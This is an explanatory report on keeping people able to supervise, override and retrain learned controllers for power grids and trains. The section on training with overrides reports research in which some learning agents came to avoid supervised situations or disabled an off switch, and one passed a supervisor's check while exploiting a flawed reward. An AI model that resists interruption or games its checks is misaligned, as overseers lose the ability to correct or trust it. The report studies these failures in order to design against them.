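Under this scoring, if p is the probability that losing the line will lead to a collapse, an alert earns 3p − 1 points on average and silence earns 1 − 11p. An alert therefore scores higher than silence when p is above one in seven, which allows up to six needless alerts for each necessary one. Alerts about lines that stay in service score zero, which again understates the nuisance to an operator.

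Alerts counted for 25% of the total score, operating the grid for 60% and using renewable energy for 15% (RTE, 2023). In *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), Artelys, the winning software company, reports an alert score of 61.1, against 49.0 and 46.6 for the next two entries. Alerts decided the result, because the second-placed entry was slightly better at running the grid and clearly better on renewables. Artelys does not report how many of its alerts were needless.

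Another approach is to train a separate model to predict a controller's failures. Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024), in *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, collected about 40,000 simulated failures of two topology controllers and of a grid left alone. Their best model correctly classified 87% of states as leading to failure or not, and did equally well on a separate set of scenarios. The average probability it gave to failure was highest five minutes beforehand, at 81%. Twenty-five minutes beforehand, it still gave a 38% probability to survival. Its most useful inputs were mainly how long particular lines had been overloaded, which an operator can already see.

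About a tenth of the failures followed the loss of one particular line. Once it was lost, no action could keep the power on for the customers behind it, and the cascade took less than 15 minutes. An alert of the 2023 kind can help in such a case because it comes before the loss, when operators can still start up a nearby power station or postpone maintenance.

By 2026, AINETUS, the grid assistant from the AI4REALNET project, had incorporated this work. Bessa lists failure prediction and uncertainty estimates among the assistant's alarm functions. According to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, one of the two applications behind it includes alerting the operator when poor data prevent the software from acting fully on its own. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's progress report to September 2025, describes better failure prediction but gives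 no detection or false-alarm rates.

### Sources of a warning

#### Simulation

The most direct method is to simulate what could go wrong. RTE (2023) provides an example controller that simulates the loss of each vulnerable line and raises alerts for the worst cases. Such a warning comes with a reason, for example that losing line 12 would load line 9 to 118% of its limit. But the simulation has to include the controller's response, since an overload that the controller can clear in one step needs no alarm. Any errors in the grid model and the forecast also carry over into the simulation.

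#### Disagreement among models

Engineers can train several networks on the same task and compare their outputs, which tend to be similar in situations like those in training and to differ in unfamiliar ones. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) applies this method to a simulated low-voltage grid with 907 nodes. Each network predicts a range of future rewards for the controller's proposed action. If all the networks predict the same wide range, the outcome is uncertain because sunshine and demand vary, and more training would not help. If each network predicts a different narrow range, the situation is unfamiliar. Zhang measures this second kind of uncertainty by how far the predictions lie from their average.

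Simpler methods, which measure how far a state lies from the training data, were almost as good as Zhang's measure at detecting unusual conditions but much worse at identifying the harmful ones. Zhang's measure had a correlation of 0.61 with the controller's loss of reward, while the simpler methods had correlations between −0.16 and −0.22. This is an advantage because an operator needs to know about the unusual days on which the controller will do badly.

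When disagreement passes a threshold, Zhang's system switches to a conventional optimiser without waiting for a person. Zhang set the threshold using a separate group of states in which the controller had done badly. With a threshold that missed 10% of those states, the optimiser took over in 75.8% of the test episodes and removed 94% of the excess cost from breaking grid limits. With a threshold that missed 20%, the optimiser took over in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88% of the excess cost. The test episodes seem to have been mostly unusual ones, so takeovers should be rarer in ordinary operation, but the controller is not much help on difficult days if the optimiser replaces it on most of them.

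Disagreement between the networks also gives no warning if they are all wrong in the same way, which can easily happen when they were trained in the same faulty simulator.

#### Evidential networks

An evidential network tries to estimate its own ignorance in a single calculation. Instead of a bare probability, it outputs an amount of evidence for each outcome. With evidence h that the grid will hold and f that it will fail, a common version calculates the probability of failure and the uncertainty u as:

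$$P(\text{fail}) = \frac{f+1}{h+f+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{h+f+2}$$

If h and f are both 9, the probability of failure is 50% and u is 10%, because the network has plenty of evidence for both outcomes. If both are zero, the probability is still 50%, but u is 100% because the network has no evidence. An ordinary network would output 50% in both cases. The method can still fail, because the network learns how much evidence to report and may report a lot for a state unlike its training data.

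AI4REALNET has worked on evidential networks and on conformal prediction, which offers an actual guarantee.

#### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns any model's forecasts into ranges with a known error rate. *Enhancing Electricity-System Resilience with Adaptive Robust Optimization and Conformal Uncertainty Characterization* (2025) uses it to put bounds on regional power outages. For a line-loading alarm, it could work as follows:

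1. Engineers set aside 99 past cases that the model did not see in training.
2. For each case, they calculate how far the actual loading exceeded the forecast.
3. They sort these errors and take the 95th smallest, which might be 6 percentage points.
4. They add it to every new forecast and raise an alarm if the total is above 100%.

A forecast of 92% becomes an upper bound of 98%, so there is no alarm. A forecast of 96% becomes 102% and triggers one. In general, with n past cases and an accepted error rate ε, engineers take the error at position ⌈(n+1)(1−ε)⌉ in the sorted list. The guarantee is then:

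$$P(\text{actual loading} \leq \text{upper bound}) \geq 1 - \varepsilon$$

This holds however poor the model is, because a poor model gets wider bounds, and it does not require a huge number of cases. But the new case must be exchangeable with the old ones, which means that the cases would be equally likely in any order.

Grid data often break this condition. Loadings at 14:00 and 14:05 resemble each other, so they are not independent cases. A new solar park or a retrained controller makes old errors a poor guide to new ones. When conditions change, the real coverage can fall far below 95% without any sign of it in the bounds. Extensions exist for some kinds of change, for example giving more weight to past cases that resemble the present, but they require some knowledge of how conditions have changed. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under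 Deployment Shift* (2026) cites several of these extensions.

The guarantee also holds only on average across all conditions. If 10% of cases occur during storms, bounds that hold in 99% of calm cases and only 60% of stormy ones still hold in 95% of cases overall. The company should therefore check coverage separately for storms, maintenance outages and other difficult conditions, and recalculate it continually from recent data.

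### False alarms

A detector can have impressive accuracy and still be wrong nearly every time it sounds, because danger is rare. Suppose one five-minute interval in 1,000 is dangerous. The detector catches 95% of the dangerous intervals, and 2% of the safe ones set it off. In 100,000 intervals, a little under a year, 100 are dangerous and 95 of those trigger an alarm. Of the 99,900 safe intervals, 1,998 also trigger one. The share of alarms that are real is:

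$$\frac{95}{95 + 1{,}998} \approx 4.5\%$$

The operator gets about six alarms a day, of which one every three or four days is real. That is four times what the attention budget in the 2021 competition allowed. It also puts the 87% accuracy of Lehna and colleagues in perspective, since half of their data came from runs about to fail. If the model's errors fell equally on both groups and one interval in 1,000 were dangerous, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. (This is probably too harsh, because the safe states in their data came from heavily loaded moments, which are the hardest to classify.)

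Raising the alarm threshold results in fewer false alarms but more missed dangers. The first two columns below are invented, and the rest follow from them.

| Dangers caught | Safe intervals that trigger an alarm | Alarms per day | Share that are real | Dangerous intervals missed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 14.7 | 2% | 1 |
| 95% | 2% | 6.0 | 4.5% | 5 |
| 80% | 0.3% | 1.1 | 21% | 21 |
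| 60% | 0.05% | 0.3 | 55% | 42 |

The best row to choose depends on who or what responds to the alarm. If the alarm starts a second automatic check, 15 false alarms a day do almost no harm. If it switches control to a fallback controller, as in Zhang's design, each false alarm slightly reduces performance. If it interrupts an operator, even six a day may be enough for the operator to learn to ignore them.

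This suggests using two stages. A sensitive detector starts a full simulation, and only alarms that the simulation confirms reach the operator. If the simulation confirms 95% of the real alarms in the second row and dismisses 90% of the false ones, the operator gets 0.8 alarms a day, about 31% of them real. Together, the two stages still catch 90% of the dangers. This works only if the simulation is quick and its errors differ from the detector's.

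A learned driving controller needs a much lower false-alarm rate, because a camera system that looks for obstacles ten times a second would produce 12 false alarms a minute at the same 2% rate. The system therefore has to combine many images before it reacts, which uses up part of the few seconds available.

#### Alarms that come too late

In the table, every caught danger counts as a success, but an alarm that arrives after the time budget has run out can't prevent harm. If 40% of the alarms for real dangers come too late, a detector that catches 95% of dangers gives a useful alarm for only 57% of them. A company should count late alarms as misses, as the 2021 competition did.

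Late alarms are also the easiest to get right. The model tested by Lehna and colleagues predicted failures most reliably five minutes before they happened. If switching takes an operator three minutes, that leaves two to notice the alarm, diagnose the problem and decide what to do. A company should therefore choose the required warning time first, then measure how many failures the model detects with that much warning. If the detection rate is poor, the alarm should start an automatic response instead of calling a person.

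On a train, the automatic response is usually simple. A driving controller that can't interpret what is ahead can slow down before alerting the supervisor, because a lower speed gives both of them more time.

### Explanations and "what-if" displays

An operator who knows that most alarms are false has to decide quickly whether to believe a new one. A list of the inputs that most influenced a neural network is little help, particularly if it only repeats that a line is overloaded. A prediction that the operator can check is more useful, such as "if line 12 fails, line 9 will trip within ten minutes". A "what-if" display also lets the operator try an alternative, such as leaving the topology as it is or starting a power station, and see the simulated result. This may reveal that the alarm is false, but not if the error is in the simulator that the alarm and the display both rely on.

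*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways an interface can support an operator. It can explain its advice, let the operator explore alternatives, prompt the operator to contribute, or show patterns in the operator's own decisions, such as a dispatcher nearly always rejecting proposals for one junction. The paper also explains why TenneT's GridOptions tool presents evidence for and against several options. A single recommendation can only be accepted or rejected, which encourages people to trust the software too much or too little. But comparing options takes longer, so this approach suits next-day planning better than an alarm with five minutes left.

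There is little evidence from operators on whether such displays improve decisions. No operators took part in the alarm competitions. AI4REALNET has developed protocols for measuring workload and trust, and CORDIS lists a user-experience evaluation of an AI congestion tool among the project's publications, but the progress report gives no results from either. On the railway, *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) tested how people judge an AI system's mistakes, using invented AI decisions. It notes that railway or AI experts would probably have judged the mistakes differently. It also cites findings that displaying uncertainty can improve cooperation between people and AI but does not always lead people to trust a system or rely on it. A good display should make operators more likely to accept correct warnings and reject false ones, rather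 than simply increase their trust, so a study has to measure how operators respond to both kinds of warning.

### The takeover screen

Everything an operator needs for a takeover should be on one screen. A reasonable order for a grid control room is:

1. **The time left to decide.** The countdown should run to the end of the time budget, not to the moment when the line trips. If the estimate is uncertain, it should use the earliest plausible time.
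2. **Who or what is in control.** This includes any commands that the equipment is still carrying out.
3. **The threatened equipment.** The screen should name the line or substation and show its present and expected loading, since an alarm for the wrong area sends the operator to the wrong place.
4. **Prepared actions.** One or two are enough, each with its simulated result beside the result of doing nothing.
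5. **The reason for the alarm.** This includes how often past alarms of the same kind were real.

The time left to act comes first in the alert because it determines how the operator should use the rest of the information. With two minutes left, they should probably choose a prepared action or the fallback controller instead of testing alternatives. A driver or remote operator supervising a train may have only seconds, so the screen should show the command to brake before any explanation.

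The countdown also needs a default for when nobody answers. The company might set the fallback controller to start automatically one minute before the deadline. The screen should show this from the beginning, so that an operator who is still thinking then isn't surprised by a second change of control.

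## Training and retraining a controller that people override

When an operator responds to an alarm by taking control, the control system records what happened. If engineers later train the controller on that record, the operator's decision influences the controller's later behavior. The controller may learn to avoid its mistake, but it may also learn to avoid situations where people intervene. What it learns depends partly on how the engineers record the override and partly on the training algorithm.

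### How an override enters the training data

Many learning algorithms work from records of single steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. An overridden step has two actions, the one the controller proposed and the one the equipment carried out. Suppose the controller proposes sending a train through a junction, but the dispatcher holds it. If the engineers log "proceed" with the poor reward that followed the hold, the controller learns that proceeding earns little. If they log "hold", it learns that holding earns little, and its estimate for proceeding doesn't change.

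Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, illustrate the danger with a warehouse robot. It receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The owner still prefers the outdoor work, but the interruptions give the robot an incentive to stay indoors. *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), a summary by MIRI, a research institute with which Armstrong was associated, describes the aim as a robot that acts as though nobody will interrupt it again, however often people have done so before.

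### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate Q(s,a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, both move the old estimate part of the way towards a new one. Q-learning calculates the new estimate from the best action available in the next state s′:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

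Sarsa uses the action that actually followed:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'_{\text{executed}}) - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here r is the reward, α sets how far each step moves the estimate, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards.

Suppose a learned dispatcher can send trains by route A or route B. Route B earns a reward of 8. Route A leads to a junction where human dispatchers hold half the trains. A train there earns 10 if it proceeds and 4 if they hold it. The discount factor γ is 1, and there are no other rewards.

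Suppose both algorithms currently estimate the value of route A as 8, have the correct values for the actions at the junction and use an α of 0.1. A train takes route A and a dispatcher holds it. Q-learning moves its estimate towards 10, the value of the best action at the junction, raising it to 8.2. Sarsa moves its estimate towards 4, the value of holding the train, lowering it to 7.6. If dispatchers hold half the trains, Q-learning's estimate eventually settles at 10 and Sarsa's at 7, the average of 10 and 4. Q-learning therefore chooses route A, and Sarsa learns to avoid the junction. If dispatchers hold a share p of the trains, Sarsa's estimate settles at 10 − 6p, so it switches to route B once they hold more than a third.

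Sarsa's estimate is correct as long as the dispatchers keep holding half the trains. But the controller trained with Sarsa now unintentionally routes trains around the junction that the dispatchers were supervising.

#### The conditions

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning still arrives at the policy that would be best without interruptions, provided that the system has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and that rewards are bounded. The learning rate must also shrink at a suitable pace, and the controller must keep trying every action in every state.

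A learning controller has to keep trying every action, which conflicts with having a reliable stop button. If people always stop it in the same situation, it never learns what would have happened otherwise. Orseau and Armstrong therefore make stop commands work only some of the time, with a probability that rises towards 100%. Under one of their formulas, with its constant set to 1, about 7% of stop commands would still fail after a million steps, or nine and a half years at one step every five minutes. A smaller constant makes these failures rarer but gives the controller less to learn from. No control room could accept such failures on live equipment, but they do no harm in a simulator, which is a good reason to train the controller there.

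Sarsa needs only a small change to gain the same property. In "Safe Sarsa", the update uses an action drawn from the controller's own policy instead of the action the supervisor imposed. Its estimate for route A then also settles at 10.

The proofs for both algorithms assume a table with a separate value for every state and action. A grid controller that reads hundreds of measurements has too many states for a table, so it uses a neural network instead. The proofs can therefore guide the choice of algorithm but don't guarantee how the controller will behave. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether engineers can easily adapt policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly.

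The problem is harder when several controllers learn side by side. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2017) gives conditions that are enough to solve it when the controllers learn about joint actions, but not when each learns independently. If a dispatcher holds one train, the controller of the train behind may observe only that the line is blocked and learn to expect a blocked line there. The paper shows that engineers can solve this by removing certain observations, if the controllers can detect interruptions. However, Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted runs is likely to introduce its own bias. For example, if dispatchers mostly hold trains on busy days, deleting those runs leaves mainly quiet days in the data.

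### Choosing what the controller should ignore

Q-learning is called off-policy because it can learn about one policy while following another, whereas Sarsa is on-policy. Langlois and Everitt (2021) show in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that these labels don't determine whether an algorithm adapts to overrides. Their "virtual Sarsa", which makes the same change as Safe Sarsa, is on-policy but ignores overrides. A company buying a controller should therefore ask which action the update uses instead of relying on the label.

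The company should also check which action the log records. If engineers record the action the controller proposed instead of the one executed, a hold appears in the data as a property of the junction, and even Q-learning adapts to it.

| Algorithm | Action in the log | Estimate for route A | Route it chooses | What that route really earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Executed | 10 | A | 7 |
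| Safe Sarsa | Executed | 10 | A | 7 |
| Sarsa | Executed | 7 | B | 8 |
| Q-learning | Proposed | 7 | B | 8 |

Langlois and Everitt also ran the algorithms in small simulated worlds. In one, a supervisor could interrupt the agent unless it first disabled an off switch. The policies from Q-learning and virtual Sarsa tended to leave the switch alone. Individual runs of virtual Sarsa fluctuated, though, probably because the learning rate was fixed. Ordinary Sarsa learned to disable the switch, as did evolution strategies, which evaluate a policy only by its total reward.

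In another world, the reward had a flaw, and the supervisor stopped any agent that exploited it in a simulated check. Q-learning kept trying to exploit the flaw, so the supervisor kept stopping it. Evolution strategies produced a policy that passed the check and exploited the flaw in the real task. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning's failure is preferable because it makes the faulty reward obvious. Similarly, a grid controller that keeps proposing a switching operation its operators reject is a nuisance, but engineers can see from the repeated proposals that something is wrong with the reward or the data.

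#### The cost of ignoring justified holds

Ignoring overrides can also reduce the reward a controller earns. In the route example, Q-learning earns 7 per train when it could earn 8, and it never improves. Langlois and Everitt found the same trade-off in a world where the agent could collect a small reward that made its later movements erratic. The algorithms that left the off switch alone took the reward, because they also ignored the erratic movements.

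The example also assumes that dispatchers hold trains at random. Suppose instead that they hold a train only when the junction is so congested that proceeding would earn 3. Holding is then the right decision, because it earns 4. But if the controller can't observe the congestion, its estimate of 10 comes entirely from the trains that dispatchers let through. Without any holds, route A would earn 6.5 on average.

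Telling the controller about the congestion before it chooses a route is better than either algorithm alone. The controller can then use route A when the junction is clear and route B when it is congested, for an average of 9, and the dispatchers have fewer trains to hold.

Langlois and Everitt note that designers can sometimes choose whether the algorithm treats an intervention as part of the environment. A sensible rule is to include regular, predictable restrictions, such as track work or a substation out for maintenance, in the state, and to keep discretionary overrides out of what the controller optimises. Orseau and Armstrong left scheduled interruptions an open problem, because a controller that will be off from 2 to 3 a.m. should prepare for the interruption without resisting it. On a grid, that could mean finishing a switching sequence by 1:50 a.m.

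### Learning from logged interventions

*UniIntervene++* (2026), a study of robot training, describes several methods that learn from human overrides. DAgger asks an expert for the right action in situations that the learner's own actions lead to. HG-DAgger lets the supervisor decide when to take over. Sirius treats each takeover both as a correction and as evidence of how far the person trusts the robot, and weights the data accordingly. These methods are attractive because people tend to intervene where the controller performs badly and so needs more data.

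However, the corrections may be poor. *Q-OIL* (2026) analyses about 40,000 steps of human intervention in robot tasks. In the same situations, the robot's final policy chose actions with estimated values at least as high as those of the human actions. The interventions were also worse than people's demonstrations. One explanation is that supervisors don't see the whole policy and may correct it towards a different strategy. A grid operator makes the same kind of correction when cancelling the first step of a sound two-step plan.

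This finding needs care when applied to a control room because *Q-OIL* evaluates people by the robot's reward. An operator who rejects a switching operation because a crew is at the substation will look mistaken if the reward doesn't account for the crew's safety.

The timing of overrides adds to the uncertainty. *GAINS* (2026), also about robots, points out that people may intervene at different times in similar situations because of reaction delays, fatigue or differences in judgement. If an operator needs six minutes to notice a problem, diagnose it and decide what to do, the controller may have acted again before the override. Training that penalises the latest action may then penalise the wrong one.

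An override shows that a person wanted something different, but not why. Around Frankfurt, staff did not follow about 30% of the recommendations from DB InfraGO's assistant. If a learned controller had made those recommendations, treating every rejection as an error would have taught it many lessons that staff did not intend. The absence of an override is just as ambiguous, because in veto mode the operator may have been too busy to intervene.

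| Reason for the override | What engineers should do with the record |
|---|---|
| The action would have broken a limit | Correct the action filter first, then add the case to training and tests |
| The operator knew something the controller didn't | Add the information to the state; don't penalise the action in general |
| The operator preferred another safe option | Ask several operators before changing the reward |
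| The operator misunderstood a sound plan | Improve the display; leave the policy alone |
| The override was part of a drill | Exclude it from training |
| Unknown | Keep it for review, not as a training label |

The override screen can offer these reasons as a short list, but operators should choose from it after the event, because under time pressure many would probably pick the first entry.

### Unfamiliar states after handback

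A person who takes over may leave the grid in a topology that the controller would never have built. If the controller was trained only on its own runs, its training included few such states, and the handback checks may keep it switched off longer than necessary.

Engineers can prepare a controller for overrides in the simulator. They can interrupt training runs at random, let a fallback controller or a recorded sequence of operator actions run for half an hour, and then return control to the learned policy. They can also start runs from the states in which operators left the real system after an override.

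Langlois and Everitt also caution that a policy shouldn't come to rely on supervisors who intervene during training but not afterwards. A driving controller that learned beside an attentive driver may never have been trained on the consequences of braking too late. Engineers should therefore test each version with and without simulated interventions.

### Feedback loops under Article 15(4)

A controller that learns from its own operation influences the data it will learn from. In the route example, Sarsa stops sending trains through the junction. If the dispatchers later stop holding trains there, route A will earn 10, but the controller will have few new records from which to learn this. Operators can strengthen this feedback loop by accepting nearly every proposal out of habit, because nearly every proposal will then look good in the log.

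Article 15(4) of the AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they enter service. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers must design these systems to eliminate the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. They must also take suitable measures against any loops that form. The wording also fits a controller whose choices distort what it learns about the grid, although the legislature may have been thinking mainly of discrimination between people.

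The article doesn't specify the measures. A grid company could keep a fixed set of test cases that no controller has influenced, and use the simulator to try actions that have become rare in operation. It could also track how much of the training data comes from the controller's own decisions. It is less clear whether the duty covers scheduled retraining on operating logs, since the controller doesn't learn between updates. The same loop can form from one version to the next, so a provider would be wise to treat this retraining as covered.

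Article 15(5) also requires security measures, including, where appropriate, measures to stop people manipulating the training data. Once engineers train the controller on override logs, anyone who can edit those logs can influence its policy. For rail systems, these duties depend on what the Commission incorporates into railway law.

### When retraining creates a new system in law

Under Article 3(23), a change to a system in service is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified controller then needs a new conformity assessment, which the provider of a grid controller carries out internally. A grid company that makes such a change to a controller it bought becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(b).

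Retraining always changes the policy, but it isn't always a substantial modification. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper written with support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, treats routine retraining on fresh data of the same kind as a grey area. It explains that Article 43(4) exempts changes to systems that keep learning if the provider determined and documented them beforehand. Scheduled retraining can also fall outside the definition of a substantial modification, which covers only unplanned changes. Article 13(3)(c) requires the instructions for use to list such predetermined changes.

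A provider therefore has good reason to write a retraining plan before the first assessment. For a topology controller, the plan might allow retraining every three months on recent grid data, provided the inputs, reward, switching actions and limits stay the same. It could require that each new version pass a fixed set of tests, including tests of stopping and handback, and that the previous version be kept ready to restore. The plan would not cover adding two substations or letting a system that only recommends actions carry them out without human approval. The second change would also alter the system's intended purpose and the oversight it needs.

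A vague plan that allows any improvement would probably not protect the provider, because changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment, as CERRE notes. If a new assessment is necessary, the provider need not repeat every test. CERRE cites the Commission's guide to product rules, which lets manufacturers reuse tests for aspects that the change doesn't affect.

A change to another system can matter too. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where an update to one AI system shifts the risk scores that other systems use. On a grid, a new solar forecasting system could take a topology controller outside its tested range even if nobody retrains the controller. The company should test the two together before it installs the new system. In June 2026, CERRE reported that the EU's AI Office was preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

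#### Controllers already in service

For controllers in service before the cut-off date, the test in Article 111(2) is whether their design has changed significantly. Recital 177 treats such a change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, but the comparison is awkward because an older controller may never have had a conformity assessment that could have covered planned retraining. One could argue either that every retraining is therefore unplanned or that new weights leave the design unchanged.

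Under the Act, routine retraining with the same inputs, actions, reward and purpose probably isn't a significant design change, as long as the risks stay the same. It is much harder to argue this for a new reward or a longer list of switching actions. The owner of an older controller should record its design and retraining routine before the cut-off date, or the owner will have little to compare later versions with.

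### Frozen policies, scheduled retraining and learning in service

A company can freeze the policy, replace it at planned intervals or let it learn while it operates. Orseau and Armstrong point out that interruptions pose no learning problem once training is complete. A frozen policy therefore can't learn to avoid its supervisors during operation, but it can still retain whatever it learned about simulated supervisors in training.

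| | Frozen policy | Scheduled retraining | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of an override on later behaviour | None | Only after engineers review the data | Possibly from the next step |
| Main technical risk | The grid or timetable changes and the policy becomes outdated | A new version loses an ability that the old one had | The policy changes between tests |
| Feedback loops | None through training | Possible from one version to the next | Continuous |
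| Position under the AI Act | Simplest, unless the use changes | Manageable with a documented plan | Needs limits set beforehand and measures under Article 15(4) |
| Reasonable use | Train driving; grid switching between updates | Grid topology; train rescheduling | Simulators, or advice with little effect on safety |

Scheduled retraining is the best default for most grid and rescheduling controllers, because engineers can examine the overrides, train in a simulator and compare the new version with the old one before it controls anything. A controller that learns in service adapts faster, but the company often knows in advance when the grid or timetable will change and can usually retrain before then. Even an unexpected change seldom justifies running a policy that nobody has tested in its current form, because the company can narrow the controller's limits or use the fallback controller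 while it retrains.

Each new version of a train-driving controller is also a change under the common safety method for railways, and being able to restore the old version counts in favour of the change.

Every update also makes some of the supervisors' experience outdated. An operator who has learned over a year that the controller never splits a certain substation may be surprised when the updated version does. Engineers can run the old and new versions on the same few hundred grid states and show operators where the two versions' proposals differ.

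## Keeping supervisors able to intervene

A grid operator with a working stop button, the authority to press it and several minutes to spare can still miss the problem or choose the wrong remedy. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* gives the classic explanation. Designers automate a task because they expect a machine to do it better than a person, then ask that same person to check the machine's work and take over when it fails. Bainbridge was writing about process plants and aircraft, but a learned topology controller puts its supervisor in the same position. The controller clears the ordinary overloads, so the supervisor gets little practice before facing one it can't clear.

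### Fading attention

Bainbridge cited older experiments suggesting that even a motivated person can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. A driver at grade of automation 2 may have to do this for much of a shift. Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich describe such work as essentially monitoring a technical system, which leads to monotony and fatigue. They also cite eye-tracking research in which drivers using ETCS watched the cab display continuously and only glanced at the track.

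Brandenburger, Wittkowski and Naumann (2017), in *Countering Train Driver Fatigue in Automatic Train Operation*, found that fatigue rose significantly in 26 train drivers during a two-hour simulator study of manual and automated driving. Brandenburger and Jipp (2017), in *Effects of expertise for automatic train operations*, timed the reactions of 26 drivers to critical events in a realistic simulator. When something stopped working normally, drivers reacted more slowly if the train had been controlling its own speed. Their expertise made no significant difference. At 160 km/h, a train travels 44 metres in each extra second before braking. Drivers in normal service are probably less alert than drivers who know that researchers are testing them.

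Accidents provide similar evidence. A study for the EU's rail research programme, *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), cites incidents on the London Underground in 2018 and the Bucharest metro in 2019. Both incidents involved trains at grade 2, and earlier research had linked both to boredom and monotony.

More automation does not always make it harder for supervisors to intervene. Too little work harms performance as much as too much (European Union Agency for Railways, 2022). In first results from another of the agency's 2022 papers, operators at grades 3 and 4 had a more balanced workload and less fatigue than at grade 2. Grade 2 may therefore be an awkward middle stage, in which the driver no longer does most of the work but still has to be ready to do it. Even with a better workload, a remote operator still has to brake through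 a data connection.

#### A Dutch simulation

Control-room staff may have the opposite problem. Dressler and colleagues report on a simulation of the busy line through Schiphol Airport, with 7 train drivers, 13 traffic controllers (who set routes) and 6 network controllers (who replan the timetable). Each team worked through a delay and a disruption, first with present-day trains and then with every train at grade 2. Participants rated their workload on a seven-point scale.

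| Role | Delay, present-day trains | Delay, automated trains | Disruption, present-day trains | Disruption, automated trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train drivers | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Traffic controllers | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Network controllers | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The increase was statistically significant for the delay but not for the disruption. Dressler and colleagues attribute the extra work to a mismatch between the information from the automated trains and the traffic management system, which did not detect or resolve conflicts in this simulation. The automated sessions always came second, and participants said that knowing the scenarios made them easier, so practice can't explain the increase, though afternoon tiredness might. The groups were small, and technical interruptions prevented the researchers from analysing participants' performance.

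This simulation suggests that automating one job can increase the work in another, and that a company should measure both workloads before it cuts staff. It doesn't predict the workload of a dispatcher who supervises a learned controller, because the trains drove themselves but no such controller rescheduled them.

### Losing track of the situation

Situational awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. Bainbridge observed that process operators often came to work 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A supervisor who has stopped following the grid when an alarm comes has to rebuild that understanding in the time left, which may be only nine minutes.

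In a 2015 report on interviews with grid operators in Vermont, Sandia National Laboratories identified situational awareness as a major contributor to successful operation. It also noted that nobody had thoroughly studied how automation would change control-room decisions. According to an older study from PNNL, another US laboratory, investigators often blame large outages on "Trees, Training, and Tools". All three contributed to the Italian blackout of 2003.

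Drivers need to know what the automation is doing and what it will do next. In the Dutch simulation, a few drivers asked for a display showing when the train would start braking. Without one, a driver approaching a signal at full speed can either trust the train or brake by hand. Earlier tests by a Dutch train operator suggested that missing information may prompt drivers to intervene, so poor awareness can also cause needless takeovers.

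### Automation bias and complacency

In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research on complacency and automation bias. Complacency means checking an automated system too little, and it appears mostly when other tasks compete for the person's attention. Automation bias leads to errors of omission and commission. A grid operator makes an error of omission by overlooking an overload because the controller raised no alarm, and an error of commission by confirming a switching operation even though another screen shows it would break the N-1 rule.

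Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both problems affect experts as well as novices, and that training or instructions cannot simply prevent them. This is a problem for Article 14(4)(b), which requires only that supervisors be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, because an operator can be aware of it and still be too busy to guard against it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) notes that over-reliance and complacency can persist even when a person keeps formal authority over the decision.

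Errors are harder to catch when a controller makes fewer of them. If one proposal in 1,000 is wrong and an operator reviews 20 per shift, the operator will see a wrong one about every 50 shifts. Reviewing only correct proposals in between can make checking seem like a waste of time.

Too little trust is also a problem. Mussi and colleagues point out that it wastes what the AI can do, while too much might lead an operator to neglect manual measures during an emergency. In the Dutch simulation, trust in automation fell from 3.5 to 3.2 on a five-point scale over the day. The interruptions may have contributed to the drop, in which case the participants were reacting sensibly to what they had seen.

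### Loss of skill

Bainbridge warned that skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has been monitoring an automated process may now be inexperienced. The first operators to supervise a learned controller will have years of manual experience, but their successors may have almost none.

The most discussed recent evidence is from medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study of experienced doctors in several hospitals that had introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies. After the introduction, the share of examinations without AI in which the doctors found a type of precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so something else that changed at the same time may have caused the drop. An earlier randomised trial had found that the same kind of AI assistance didn't improve detection, which makes it less obvious that doctors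 came to depend on it.

Aviation has been automated for longer, and research cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* indicates that pilots' hand-flying skills remain largely intact while their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next gets worse. If this also holds in a control room, operators who have worked with a learned controller for five years will still know how to open a breaker but will be worse at deciding which one to open. Drills that practise only the takeover command would not address this decline.

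Dressler and colleagues add that drivers can also lose their familiarity with the automation. Those trained for automated trains may spend most of their time driving manually because few such trains are available.

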